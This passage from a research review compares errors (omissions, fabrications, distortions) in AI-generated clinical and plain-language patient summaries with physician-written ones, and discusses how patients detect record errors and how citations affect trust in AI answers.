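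Some researchers count an omission only if it could cause harm, while others count harmless ones too. A reviewer in San Francisco recorded the absence of a positive cocaine test as an omission while describing it as "not extremely relevant". Asgari and colleagues labelled an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, which was true of 286 of the 1,712 omissions (17%) and 84 of the 191 fabrications (44%). A fabrication was therefore much more likely to be major, but there were still more than three major omissions for every major fabrication.

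In the San Francisco study, omissions had a higher average harm score than fabrications (0.67 versus 0.42), the reverse of the result from the mock consultations. I think both results are plausible, given what each group counted. Many of the San Francisco fabrications were sensible standard advice, while the omissions in the mock consultations included many minor remarks.

A doctor's willingness to sign a summary is a different standard from a count of its errors. Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, asked doctors at Imperial College Healthcare in London whether they would sign GPT-4's summaries. In the final test, the doctors said yes to eight of the nine, but wanted minor changes to five of those eight first. Counting errors would have shown faults in at least those five and made the result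 look much worse.

The number of omissions counted also depends on what the researchers gave the model. Williams and colleagues supplied one note and checked the summary against it, so information found only in other clinicians' notes could not count as an omission. They also excluded notes that were too long for GPT-3.5. This kind of count measures how well a model selects from what it has read. It does not cover the failure that the Mount Sinai figure suggests, in which the tool never reads the relevant note.

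Developers can also reduce one kind of error at the expense of the other. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models* reports that, in an intensive care setting, GPT-4 produced four fabrications while ChatGPT and Llama 2 produced none, but evaluators found their summaries less comprehensive. A model that makes fewer statements has fewer chances to make a false one, so a low fabrication rate is hard to interpret without the omission rate.

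### Clinicians' own summaries

Clinicians make the same kinds of error. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions. GPT-4 did better in their two best experiments, averaging about three omissions per note in one and two in the other, including minor ones. But they chose these two from 18 after repeatedly adjusting the prompts on only 25 consultations, so the results on new patients would probably be somewhat worse.

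Direct comparisons of AI and physician summaries give mixed results. At a Dutch academic hospital, clinicians rated 292 pairs of discharge summaries without knowing whether a physician or an AI had written each one. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that the AI summaries were more concise than the physicians' and about as correct, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI summary in 85.3%.

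An older model also did worse than physicians on correctness. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had three physicians compare AI and physician-written notes for 50 patients moving from the emergency department to a hospital ward. They found incorrect content in 9.6% of the AI notes and 2.0% of the physicians' notes. Gaps in the AI notes seemed more dangerous than fabrications. Of the completeness ratings for the AI notes, 8.7% indicated a potentially serious safety problem, compared with none for the physicians' notes. All the fabrications carried little or no risk.

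Oddly, an automated measure of faithfulness scored the AI notes in that study higher than the physicians' notes (0.691 against 0.456). Physicians may write partly from memory, and a program that has only the source notes cannot distinguish a remembered fact from an invented one. Several of the researchers worked for Abstractive Health, which develops summarization software, so they had no obvious reason to make the AI notes look worse than they were.

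*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested an Epic tool on 100 admissions at NYU Langone. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, residents edited less of the AI drafts than of the physician-written ones, but senior physicians then found more inaccuracies in the AI versions.

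AI did better on smaller tasks. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* reports 11 inaccuracies in AI summaries of 70 simulated primary care records and 12 in the clinicians' own summaries. One of the 11 was an invented reason for a higher dose of a diabetes drug. The summary attributed the higher dose to worsening control, but the record attributed it to the patient's tolerance of the drug. In another blinded comparison, *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, physicians rated AI's one-line summaries more accurate and complete than those of their colleagues.

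The doctor who writes a discharge summary has often looked after the patient for days and knows what mattered. That advantage is smaller when both the doctor and the model start from an unfamiliar record, which may explain why AI matched or beat clinicians on the smaller tasks. A patient who uses an AI discharge summary instead of a doctor's may therefore get a less complete one, but this is much less of a concern if the patient would otherwise have had no summary.

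### The ratio of omissions to fabrications

The table compares the four sets of counts that include both kinds of error. For the mock consultations, it counts contradictions, unsupported causes and errors of context as distortions, though the categories match only roughly.

| Source | Unit | Omissions | Fabrications | Distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Errors in 100 summaries | 64 | 48 | 10 |
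| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences, from 450 notes | 1,712 | 82 | 109 |
| Kahl and colleagues | Comments on 147 summaries | 46 | 5, including distortions | Not separate |
| Stanford pilot, as reported by TechTarget | Affected summaries out of 100 | 25 | 2 | 20 |

Omissions outnumber fabrications in all four studies. This is true for both GPT-4 and the newer Gemini model, and whether reviewers checked every sentence or busy physicians left comments. Galen Growth, a market research firm, reports second-hand that roughly three-quarters of the errors in a Mayo Clinic study of five platforms were omissions, which would fit this pattern. It is therefore fairly certain that omissions are more common. The difference probably doesn't come from reviewers looking harder for omissions, since omissions are harder to find than fabrications and some of the researchers could not count omissions from notes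 the model never received.

The ratio of omissions to fabrications is very uncertain. It was 1.3 to 1 in San Francisco, or 1.9 to 1 without the guesses at redacted text. At Stanford, 12.5 summaries had omissions for every one that had fabrications. When distortions are counted with fabrications as false statements, the ratio of omissions to false statements is about 1.1 to 1 in San Francisco and at Stanford, while the other two remain at about 9 to 1. Eliminating fabrications from the Stanford summaries would have removed very little of their false information.

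All of these ratios also depend on clinicians' judgements of what other clinicians need to know, so they could be quite different for plain-language summaries written for patients.

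## Plain-language versions judged by clinicians and by families

A plain-language summary has to be correct and understandable to its reader. Clinicians can judge whether it is correct but can only guess how a patient will read it. Patients and relatives know whether it makes sense to them, but a summary that makes sense can still be wrong. Most researchers have asked only clinicians to judge the summaries, and those who included patients or families mostly asked them how clear and helpful the summaries were.

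### Notes from a children's cardiac unit

Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, showed the same summaries to clinicians and families. For each of 50 children who had been in the cardiac intensive care unit of a Stanford hospital, they gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, only the assessment and plan from two consecutive daily notes. This is the part of a note where the doctor sets out what is wrong and what happens next. The prompt asked for six to eight sentences about what had changed, at a sixth-to-eighth-grade reading level (roughly ages 11 to 14).

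Two cardiologists and two parents rated each summary, from a group of eight paediatric cardiologists and ten parents of cardiology patients. All raters had the note beside the summary. None of the parents had a medical background or were given notes about their own children. Raters answered every question on a scale from 1 to 4, with 4 the best.

| Question | Who answered | Average |
|---|---|---|
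| Is it easy to read? | Parents | 3.36 |
| Does it help you understand what changed? | Parents | 3.25 |
| Would it help while your own child was in hospital? | Parents | 3.26 |
| Would it help on top of what the medical team tells you? | Parents | 3.36 |
| Would it help a patient's family? | Cardiologists | 2.97 |
| Is it accurate? | Cardiologists | 3.19 |
| Does it include all key information? | Cardiologists | 3.04 |
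| Is it free of any need for revision? | Cardiologists | 2.96 |
| Is it clinically "aligned"? | Cardiologists | 2.90 |

Helpfulness was the only quality that both groups rated. The parents' three answers averaged 3.29, against 2.97 for the cardiologists. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007) but not large. The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen parent's rating would be higher than a randomly chosen cardiologist's about 61% of the time, counting ties as half.

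The parents did not rate accuracy or completeness. Han and colleagues write that physicians judged accuracy "less favorably than parents", but they describe no accuracy question for parents and report no accuracy score from them. So the study can't show whether parents overlooked errors. Parents had the note and might have spotted some, but they weren't asked to look for them. The same summary can deserve a high rating from a parent for readability and a low one from a cardiologist for an omission.

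The averages also give some idea of how often the cardiologists were unhappy. Given the spread of the scores, between 8% and 24% of their completeness ratings must have been in the lower half of the scale, along with between 5% and 15% of their accuracy ratings. (This treats the published spreads as standard deviations. The paper labels them standard errors, but they are far too large for that with 100 ratings per question.)

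Parents found some summaries very helpful that clinicians had rated low for helpfulness. Han and colleagues don't say how many there were or what the clinicians disliked about them. Perhaps the parents liked a clear text without knowing what it left out, or perhaps the cardiologists misjudged what a worried parent wants from a summary. Han and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and warn that evaluations without parents may underestimate the value of such summaries. That seems fair for helpfulness, but the study's only evidence on omissions is the cardiologists' ratings.

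The parents may also have been easier to please than most. Han and colleagues recruited them from an advocacy group and the hospital's own cardiology ward, and they were more comfortable with language models than the physicians were. The summaries came out at a grade 10.6 reading level, well above the level in the prompt, and these parents still found them easy, but others might not. In another respect the test was harder than real life, because the parents were reading about a stranger's child, without the knowledge they would have after a day at their own child's bedside.

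### Rewritten discharge summaries

In 2023, doctors at NYU Langone Health in New York used GPT-4 to rewrite 50 general medicine discharge summaries in plain language, after refining the prompt over six weeks and hundreds of iterations. *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language* (Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average length fell from 1,520 words to 338, and the reading level from eleventh grade to sixth. Scores on a standard checklist for the understandability of patient materials rose from 13% to 81%. Two physicians who had helped develop the prompt filled in the checklist, and no patient rated the summaries.

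Resident physicians then compared each new version with the original, with two reviewing each summary. In 54 of the 100 reviews, they rated the new version completely correct. Of the other 46 reviews, 24 mainly concerned omissions, four concerned fabrications and 18 fell into neither group. The residents noted a possible safety risk in 18 of the 100 reviews. Omissions outnumbered fabrications, as they also did in summaries written for clinicians.

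One summary included a fabricated reason for coming to hospital, chest pain, which the account of the stay never mentioned. Another said the doctors "gave water pills for heart problems", which a patient could take to mean that her heart had got worse, when she was only resuming her usual medication. A third left out two nonspecific findings on a scan, much like the nodule in the invented example.

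The study's measure of completeness could easily miss such an omission. The residents checked whether eight elements were present, including the diagnoses, the procedures and the course of the stay. The team had deliberately excluded the section on diagnostic studies from the patient version. The residents rated the summary "entirely complete" in 56 reviews, but a summary could receive that rating without mentioning any scan result.

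Even physicians with both texts in front of them found accuracy hard to judge. The two residents agreed on whether a summary was completely correct only 48% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected if each had called 54% of summaries correct at random. The exact error counts are therefore somewhat uncertain, and it is unrealistic to expect patients to do the same check reliably.

Zaretsky and colleagues worried more about fabrications than omissions, because patients also receive the original document and can find the missing information there. But patients would have to read the original to find it, and the short version was meant to spare them that.

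In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, German researchers Rust, Frings and colleagues (2025) later tested whether a longer text would leave out less. They had GPT-4o simplify 20 cardiology discharge summaries twice, first from the whole document and then one section at a time. The originals had a median of 287 words, the whole-document versions 382 and the section-by-section versions 866. Twelve physicians rated the results, three for each text. They agreed that the text was complete in 78% of ratings for the whole-document versions and 92% for the section-by-section versions, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They agreed that it was correct in 85% and 80% of ratings respectively, so the extra text did not make the summaries more accurate.

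Medication doses were missing only from the whole-document versions. Rust and colleagues call these omissions perhaps the most critical problem they found. A patient might at least notice them, because the drug name has no dose beside it.

A wrong tense is much harder for a patient to spot. GPT-4o presented an old diagnosis as a current one, and a physician objected that "2 vessels WERE blocked, not ARE blocked". Rust and colleagues suspect the model made this error because they had removed the dates to protect patients' privacy, so it may be rarer with a patient's own record. Another physician found "a different heartbeat" too superficial a description of atrial flutter, a specific heart rhythm disorder.

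Some wording was accurate but frightening. GPT-4o described a patent foramen ovale, which is generally harmless, as "a small hole in your heart" present since birth. That sentence would pass a check for faithfulness, but it could mislead a patient about how serious her condition was. The physicians rated most of the texts as comprehensible to patients, but this was again the opinion of doctors. One of them doubted whether a patient without background knowledge would understand terms that had only been translated.

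More recently, researchers at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid tested several language models on medical reports and found that oversimplification, fabrications and incoherence were still problems, according to *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026).

### What patients gain

Patients do seem to benefit from these versions. Mannhardt and colleagues gave their 200 volunteers AI help with some of the strangers' notes they read. The fullest help combined a simplified version, definitions, common questions, key information and a to-do list. With it, average scores on questions about what the patient had to do next rose from 0.54 to 0.61. The gain was clearer for real notes (0.45 to 0.54) than for notes a clinician had written for the study, where it was not statistically significant.

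The volunteers' confidence in their own understanding rose much more than their scores did. On scales from 0 to 3, their rating of how well they understood the patient's care rose from 1.45 to 2.25, and their confidence about the next steps rose from 2.17 to 2.95. With the AI's help, they were almost as confident as the scale allowed, but they still missed about 40% of the available marks. Confidence ratings and comprehension scores measure different things, and some of the confidence was deserved, but a patient who feels sure that she has understood is less likely to ask anyone questions.

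Three clinicians found 82 errors in the AI material for 12 notes, and considered 28 of them potentially harmful and misleading. Of the 82 errors, 81 were in the material for the eight real notes. Many were minor, such as defining "lower outer quadrant" as if the term always referred to the breast.

The errors had no visible effect on the volunteers' scores. Mannhardt and colleagues think this is because the errors affected the test questions for only one note, and because volunteers could still open the original. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether readers notice mistakes. At the end, the researchers gave the volunteers a list of the false and misleading passages, with corrections. Asking them beforehand which passages looked wrong would have been a useful experiment.

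Patients' confidence has also risen sharply in studies of scan reports. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, 26% of patients were confident they understood the original reports and 98% were confident they understood the AI summaries. In 83% of ratings, radiologists said the summaries represented the findings "extremely" or "very" well. Presumably, some patients felt confident they understood summaries that a radiologist had reservations about.

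AI versions may help patients most when the original report is hardest to understand. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 61 patients rated reports without knowing which ones an AI had written. They rated the AI versions as more readable, by 1.19 points for simple cases and 1.80 for complex ones. Comparisons like this favor the AI somewhat, because the original was never meant for patients. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* makes this point about its own large effects. A comparison with a plain-language version written by a person would be fairer, but few hospitals have staff with time to write one.

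Randomized trials in real consultations are a better guide to what happens in practice. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for two such trials at a neurosurgery department in Dresden, Germany. Some patients would receive a plain-language version of their referral letter or discharge summary before seeing the doctor, and the others would not. The trials would compare how the two groups rated the communication and how long their consultations took.

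Results of what appears to be one of these trials came out in autumn 2026. In *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Xi, 2026), patients who received the summaries reported better interactions. *¿Merece la pena usar la IA para preparar al paciente* (Redacción Médica, 2026) describes modest improvements in satisfaction and consultation length, and notes that the study did not look at effects on health.

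The Dresden plan called for "medically validated" summaries, meaning that patients would not receive the model's output unchecked. They would also see a doctor soon afterwards who could correct any misunderstanding. If the trial followed this plan, its result supports AI summaries with both safeguards, which someone who asks ChatGPT about a new scan report at night does not have.

### Simple wording and exact meaning

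Zaretsky and colleagues blame many of their omissions on the prompt, which they had optimized for readability. Short sentences and short documents count as more understandable, and they leave less room for a complicated illness. Simplification can also change the meaning of a single sentence. Suppose the radiologist in the invented example had written "RLL nodule likely benign, malignancy not excluded, repeat CT 6 mo". Here are two ways to simplify it:

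> The spot on your lung is harmless, but you should have another scan in six months.

> The spot on your lung is probably harmless, but the scan cannot rule out cancer, so you should have another scan in six months.

The first version is a distortion. It turns "likely" into a certainty and drops the reason for the second scan, so a patient might well skip it. Yet it does better on the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, the formula that most of these studies use to estimate how many years of schooling a text demands:

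$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The first version has 16 words and 19 syllables, for a grade of 4.7. The second has 24 words and 31 syllables, for a grade of 9.0. The formula does not measure meaning, and words that express doubt raise the grade by making a sentence longer. A developer who adjusts a prompt until the grade is low enough may therefore remove the doubt unintentionally.

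But the conflict is partly avoidable. Splitting the second version into three sentences at the commas lowers its grade to 2.8, below that of the distorted version, and keeps every word that expresses doubt. The result is eight words longer. Rust and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The section-by-section texts were far longer than the whole-document ones but scored at least as well on all three German readability formulas. However, the physicians worried that patients might not get through texts of that length.

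Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, measured the trade-off on a larger scale. They generated 500 artificial menstrual health records, each listing one day's data, such as cycle phase, sleep and heart rate, with some entries missing as they would be in a real tracking app. GPT-4o and two smaller models each summarized every record under three prompts, producing 4,500 summaries.

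The first prompt asked only for a friendly summary in simple language. The second told the models to make only claims that the record supports, hedge when the evidence is incomplete, suggest no diagnoses, keep important qualifiers, and avoid alarming or overly reassuring the reader. The third added plain-language definitions of medical terms from a database. Programs then scored the summaries, and the table gives averages over the three models.

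| Prompt | Claims without support | Uncertain points stated as definite | Important data omitted | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 24.2% | 29.7% | 22.0% | 8.6 |
| Rules | 18.8% | 26.3% | 20.5% | 10.6 |
| Rules and definitions | 17.8% | 24.8% | 19.4% | 11.0 |

The rules helped all three models convey uncertainty, but only slightly. The summaries became about two school grades harder to read and still stated roughly a quarter of the uncertain points as if they were definite. The longer summaries also made more than twice as many claims about uncertain points once the definitions were included, so the number of overconfident claims per summary may not have fallen.

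It is unclear how much of the extra difficulty the rules caused. The first prompt addressed the model as a "helpful health assistant", while the others addressed a "highly precise clinical summarization assistant", and that difference alone may have made the writing stiffer. The reading grade also counts a long medical term as difficult even when its definition follows immediately.

The scores for accuracy have weaknesses too. To detect whether a claim was hedged, the program largely searched for words such as "may" and "likely". The program that checked for omissions sometimes missed paraphrased information, which may explain why the smallest model appeared to omit more under the stricter prompts. Ayadi and colleagues did not compare any of the scores with human judgement, and no patient read the summaries.

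Their example of one record in three versions also shows how an instruction to preserve uncertainty can go wrong. Given the simple request, GPT-4o wrote 92 words, including praise for a good night's sleep. Given the rules and definitions, it wrote 191 words and mentioned that the data had "a confidence score of 0.86", which is faithful to the record but which few patients would know how to use.

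## Patients who find errors in their own records

About one in five patients who read their doctors' notes say they have found a mistake in them. Patients can often check statements about their own lives, and they sometimes catch errors that nobody could find by comparing a summary with the record. They are much less able to judge what a test result means or to notice that a finding they never heard about is missing.

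### Surveys of patients who read their notes

*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of patients at three US health systems. Of the 136,815 patients invited, 21.7% responded, and 22,889 had read at least one note in the past year and answered the questions about mistakes. Among these readers, 21.1% said they had found a mistake at some point, not counting spelling and typing errors, and another 13% were not sure. Of those who had found one, 32% called the worst mistake somewhat serious and 10% called it very serious. About 9% of all the readers had therefore found a mistake they considered at least somewhat serious.

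The researchers sorted 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. The most common concerned diagnoses (28%), medical history (24%), medications or allergies (14%), and tests and procedures (8%). One patient's notes mentioned lung cancer that the patient had never had. Another 23 patients found somebody else's information in their notes, and 12 found left and right confused, including a note that named the wrong eye for an upcoming operation.

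Nobody checked these reports against the records, and some may be disagreements between patient and doctor. People who had found a mistake may also have been more willing to respond. More fundamentally, the survey covers only the mistakes patients found, so it can't show what share of all mistakes they catch. Bell and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that at least half of electronic records contain an error. If so, many readers probably missed some.

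In a smaller pilot, OpenNotes researchers gave patients of 41 doctors an online form for commenting on their notes. Clinicians confirmed 64% of the items patients flagged as definite or possible safety concerns, and 57% of the cases led to a change in the record or in care. Only one in 12 patients who read their notes used the form, and 23% of those raised a safety concern, or about 2% of readers. The survey figure is ten times higher partly because it covers every note a patient had ever read. Many patients also don't report suspected errors. In *Speaking up about patient-perceived serious visit note errors* (Lam, Bourgeois and Dong, 2021), only about half of those who thought they had found a serious mistake reported it.

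In the 2017 survey, 25.6% of patients with a master's or doctoral degree had found a mistake, compared with 12.0% of those with a high school education or less. The second group's notes are unlikely to have contained half as many mistakes, so the people who would gain most from a plain-language summary are probably also the ones who miss the most errors in the original. People who worked in health care were more likely to have found a mistake (31%, compared with 19% of everyone else), as were patients in fair or poor health, presumably because their records are longer and contain more mistakes.

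Surveys of users of a London patient portal produced somewhat lower figures. Freise, Neves and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, asked only about errors noticed that day, and 12.4% of 210 responses mentioned one. In *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 17.8% of 445 patients had noticed errors in their records. Some of these errors were wrong addresses or appointments, which patients can spot without medical knowledge.

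Discharge summaries are closer to what an AI product gives a patient. *Patients and families reading their discharge summaries* (DesRoches, Herzig and Dong, 2025) surveyed people who had gone home from two Boston hospitals between May 2022 and February 2023, when clinicians almost certainly still wrote the summaries. Of the respondents, 72% said reading the summary helped them understand the next steps in their care, and 74% said it helped them know how to take their medications. Over a quarter reported a concern, including 5% with a concern about taking a medication and 9.4% with one about next steps.

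A correct summary can still worry or confuse a patient, so some concerns may not be errors. The sample was also small, with 392 respondents (19.5% of those surveyed at one hospital and 4.9% at the other), so the survey's results are only a rough guide to patients in general.

### What patients are able to verify

How well a patient can check a statement depends mostly on where the information came from.

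| Kind of statement | Can the patient check it? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and past events | Usually better than anyone | Dates and details fade |
| What the doctor said | Yes, if she remembers | The doctor may remember it differently |
| Medications taken | Usually | She may forget names and doses |
| Family history | Often better than the record | She may not know a relative's exact diagnosis |
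| Test values | Yes, by matching numbers | She needs the original report |
| What a result means | Usually not | A normal variation can look alarming |
| Whether a missing item matters | Usually not | She may not know the item exists |

A pianist in the 2017 survey saw a doctor about pain in one hand, then read in the note that there was no such pain. Specialist knowledge could not have revealed that mistake. Medical history was also the most common subject of the serious errors described in *Users' Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records*, among both mental health patients and other patients.

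Patients also reported that their notes described conversations and examinations that had never taken place. They could have forgotten them, but Bell and colleagues point to a study in which researchers sent actors to see doctors and recorded the visits. The doctors' notes included some findings from examinations or questions that were not on the recordings. Memory is less reliable for routine checks. *Concordance between self-report and medical records of preventive healthcare delivery* compared patients' answers with their records at four Aboriginal health services in Australia. It concludes that the record is probably more accurate on whether staff had measured a patient's waist or blood pressure, because staff are unlikely to have made those entries up.

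A patient knows whether she still takes a particular tablet, but she may not list all her medications when asked. Staff interviewed for *Exploring Medical Information Needs and Accessibility in Swedish Dental Care* described people who said they took no medications and turned out to take seven. Recognizing a wrong entry in a list is probably easier than producing the list from memory, so a patient reading a summary would have an advantage.

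Records of family history can be very poor. *Family history recording in UK general practice* compared the records of 62 patients with what the patients said about illness in their families. Of the 185 conditions the patients reported, 8% were recorded correctly and 83% were inaccurate or missing. This comparison treats the patients' accounts as correct, which they may not be. In *Adaptation and pilot implementation of a hereditary cancer risk-assessment tool*, patients' answers about breast cancer in a parent, sibling or child matched the genetic counselor's record only 67% of the time.

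Patients can do a simple version of a professional checker's work on test results when they have a second document to compare. One patient in the 2017 survey saw a count of 399 for a type of immune cell in the doctor's note and 219 in the laboratory report. Another noticed that the summary of a pathology report listed two cancerous lymph nodes, while the detailed report listed three. The doctor had read only the summary, and the patient said the difference changed the treatment options.

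It is harder for patients to know what a number means. A patient in London wrote that they did not understand "how worried I need to be when test results are out of ..." But patients sometimes know the fact that explains a result. *Patient identification of diagnostic safety blindspots*, by Bell, Bourgeois and colleagues, describes a doctor who wanted a follow-up test for low hemoglobin until the patient mentioned having donated blood two days before the visit.

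Their paper is a closer analysis of the serious mistakes from the 2017 survey. They identified 962 problems that could affect a diagnosis and that clinicians would have had difficulty seeing, and 38% of these were omissions. Patients did spot these omissions, but many were of things they already knew, such as chest pain they had told the doctor about. The woman in the invented example doesn't know about the nodule on her lung.

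Professionals also struggle to spot omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians found only 50.4% of omissions even with the source document beside them.

### Errors inherited from the record

One patient in the survey, who had mono (glandular fever), got a rash after taking penicillin for a throat infection. The record then listed a penicillin allergy, which two doctors later brought up. The patient insisted that it was not an allergy but a bad reaction to a drug that should not have been prescribed.

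Suppose a patient's record wrongly lists a penicillin allergy, and an AI summary tells the patient, "You are allergic to penicillin." The summary is faithful to the record, so the error is in the record. The patient would also object to this sentence if the record listed no allergy, but then the error would be a fabrication in the summary.

As with the wrong smoking history in the invented example, comparing the summary with the record cannot reveal an allergy error that was copied from the record. Two patients could have identical records and summaries listing a penicillin allergy when only one of them is allergic. Anyone comparing the two texts has the same evidence for both patients and must reach the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. A more careful reader or a better model doesn't help, because the missing information is in neither text. The comparison can raise a suspicion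 only if the record contradicts itself, for example if another note says that the patient has since taken penicillin safely.

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *VeriFact* that their automated checker treats everything in the record as true. They add that even after a doctor corrects an error in a newer note, the checker may still find the old note and count it as support for the error.

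*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) shows how a doubtful diagnosis can pass from a note into a summary. The experiment used notes from 300 hospital stays. One language model rewrote a passage and then added a diagnosis that was not in the record, worded as a possibility. A second model summarized each stay from the notes with and without the addition.

The planted diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of the summaries if it often occurs with the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% if it does not. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Standard quality scores for the summaries showed no detectable change. The summaries almost always described the diagnosis as only possible, so they were faithful to the altered notes.

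A clinician on the team reviewed 24 cases and considered only 14 of the planted diagnoses unsupported, so the percentages partly reflect additions that were medically reasonable. Seven of the 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

AI also writes some of the notes that later summaries draw on. "AI scribes" draft notes from the conversation during a visit, and *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) includes user complaints about invented diagnoses, patient history and treatment plans. MDLinx's *'Please, please proofread your AI notes'* (2026) retells a Reddit post by a physician assistant on medical leave who found wrong dates for the start of symptoms in AI-written notes. Other clinicians had already copied the dates into later notes. This is a single online anecdote, but it shows how copying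 can make an error look consistent across a record, and how a patient can still recognize it from knowing when the illness began.

Patients can catch errors that a summary inherits from the record because they have evidence from outside the record. But they can't tell from the summary alone whether the AI introduced a mistake or copied it. To find out, they have to check the note, and provenance links, which connect a phrase in the summary to its source, can take them to the right passage. The source matters because a new summary may remove the AI's own mistake, but a mistake in the record can return in every future summary until the provider corrects it. In the 2017 survey, some patients got a correction quickly, while others spent months asking for one or never heard back.

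### Mistakes the patient never gets to see

A summary could also make the record's errors harder to find. One patient who discovered that a note described fainting symptoms as pain told the researchers, "Without open notes I would never have known about the mistake." If a summary had said only that the patient came in with symptoms and would have more tests, the patient would have seen nothing to object to, and the error would have stayed in the record for the next doctor to read.

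The experiment with planted diagnoses suggests that this could happen often. The main model left at least three-quarters of the planted diagnoses out of its summaries, so a patient reading only the summary could have caught at most a quarter of them. A patient reading the notes would do better if she noticed more than a quarter. The comparison is probably unfair to summaries, since a good summary should leave out many doubtful diagnoses. A wrong medication or smoking history would probably carry over more often.

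However, many patients never open their notes. In the OpenNotes pilot, 44% read theirs. If the others read a short summary, they would have an extra chance to find mistakes, and plain wording might expose an error that abbreviations had hidden. A respondent quoted in *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* reported often finding errors in the notes in the after-visit summary, the short document patients receive after an appointment.

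No published study appears to have tested whether patients find more errors in their records by reading the full note or a summary. The closest is *Patients' perceptions of their doctors' notes and after‐visit summaries* (Belyeu, Klein and colleagues, 2017), in which 27 patients with poorly controlled diabetes read their latest note and after-visit summary and gave their opinions of both. The summaries were not written by AI.

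A proper test would have to use patients' own records. Researchers could first interview patients about their history and medications to identify real mistakes in their notes, then give half of them the notes and the other half an AI summary of them, and count how many mistakes each group finds.

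## What readers go by when they cannot check

Patients who can't check a summary have to decide whether to believe it from what they can see: whether it has citations, how long it is, how sure it sounds, and who is said to have written or reviewed it. A cue is useful only if it appears more often on correct output than on incorrect output. Otherwise it encourages *over-reliance* (accepting AI output that is wrong) rather than *appropriate reliance* (accepting what is right and rejecting what is wrong). Researchers have tested all of these cues on answers to medical or general questions, but apparently not on summaries of people's own records.

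### Citations

A *citation* in an AI answer points to a document said to support it. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each put ten questions to GPT-4 through a website in March 2024. Participants could ask about anything, not just health, and the answers were at most three sentences long. Depending on their group, they saw no citations, one or five, shown as bracketed numbers. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 110 got web pages that a Google search had returned for the answer's text. The other 87 got random pages from searches for earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

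Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Trust was significantly higher with one citation than with none, but not significantly higher with five than with one. The citations were no reason to think an answer more accurate, because GPT-4 had written its answer before the search and the number of citations depended only on the participant's group.

Of the 197 participants, 83 (42%) checked at least one citation, and they did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers. Checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address, not opening the page. People with five citations were more likely to check than those with one (58% against 25%), though a mouse crossing the text is also more likely to hit one of five numbers by accident.

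When participants checked random citations, their trust in those answers averaged 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. This suggests that the mere presence of citations raises trust, and that readers correct for this only when they check them. This is plausible because a bracketed number looks the same whether it leads to a relevant page or an irrelevant one, but the evidence is weaker than it appears.

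One problem is that participants may have checked because they already doubted the answer. They gave their rating after they had the chance to check, so a low rating could reflect either an irrelevant address or their earlier doubt. Ding and colleagues predicted that people who distrust an answer would check more, and they found that checking and low trust went together. Some of the answers whose random citations were checked would probably have received low ratings anyway.

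The size of the effect is also odd. Across all answers, random citations lowered trust by 0.27 points compared with relevant ones, but only people who checked the citations could have known they were random. If people checked about a tenth of the answers, trust in those answers would have had to fall by 2.7 points to produce that gap, and an average of 7.55 is far too high for that. Most of the gap probably comes from chance differences between the groups of 87 and 110 people. The analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes such differences look more certain than they are. Ding and colleagues also report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but in their regression it was only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, a difference that could easily be chance.

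Participants who checked a random citation showed no significant loss of trust in the answers that followed, an unexpected result that may be the most worrying one for a patient.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on incorrect answers and more on correct ones when the answers came with sources. The researchers add that junk sources or broken links presumably would not have this effect.

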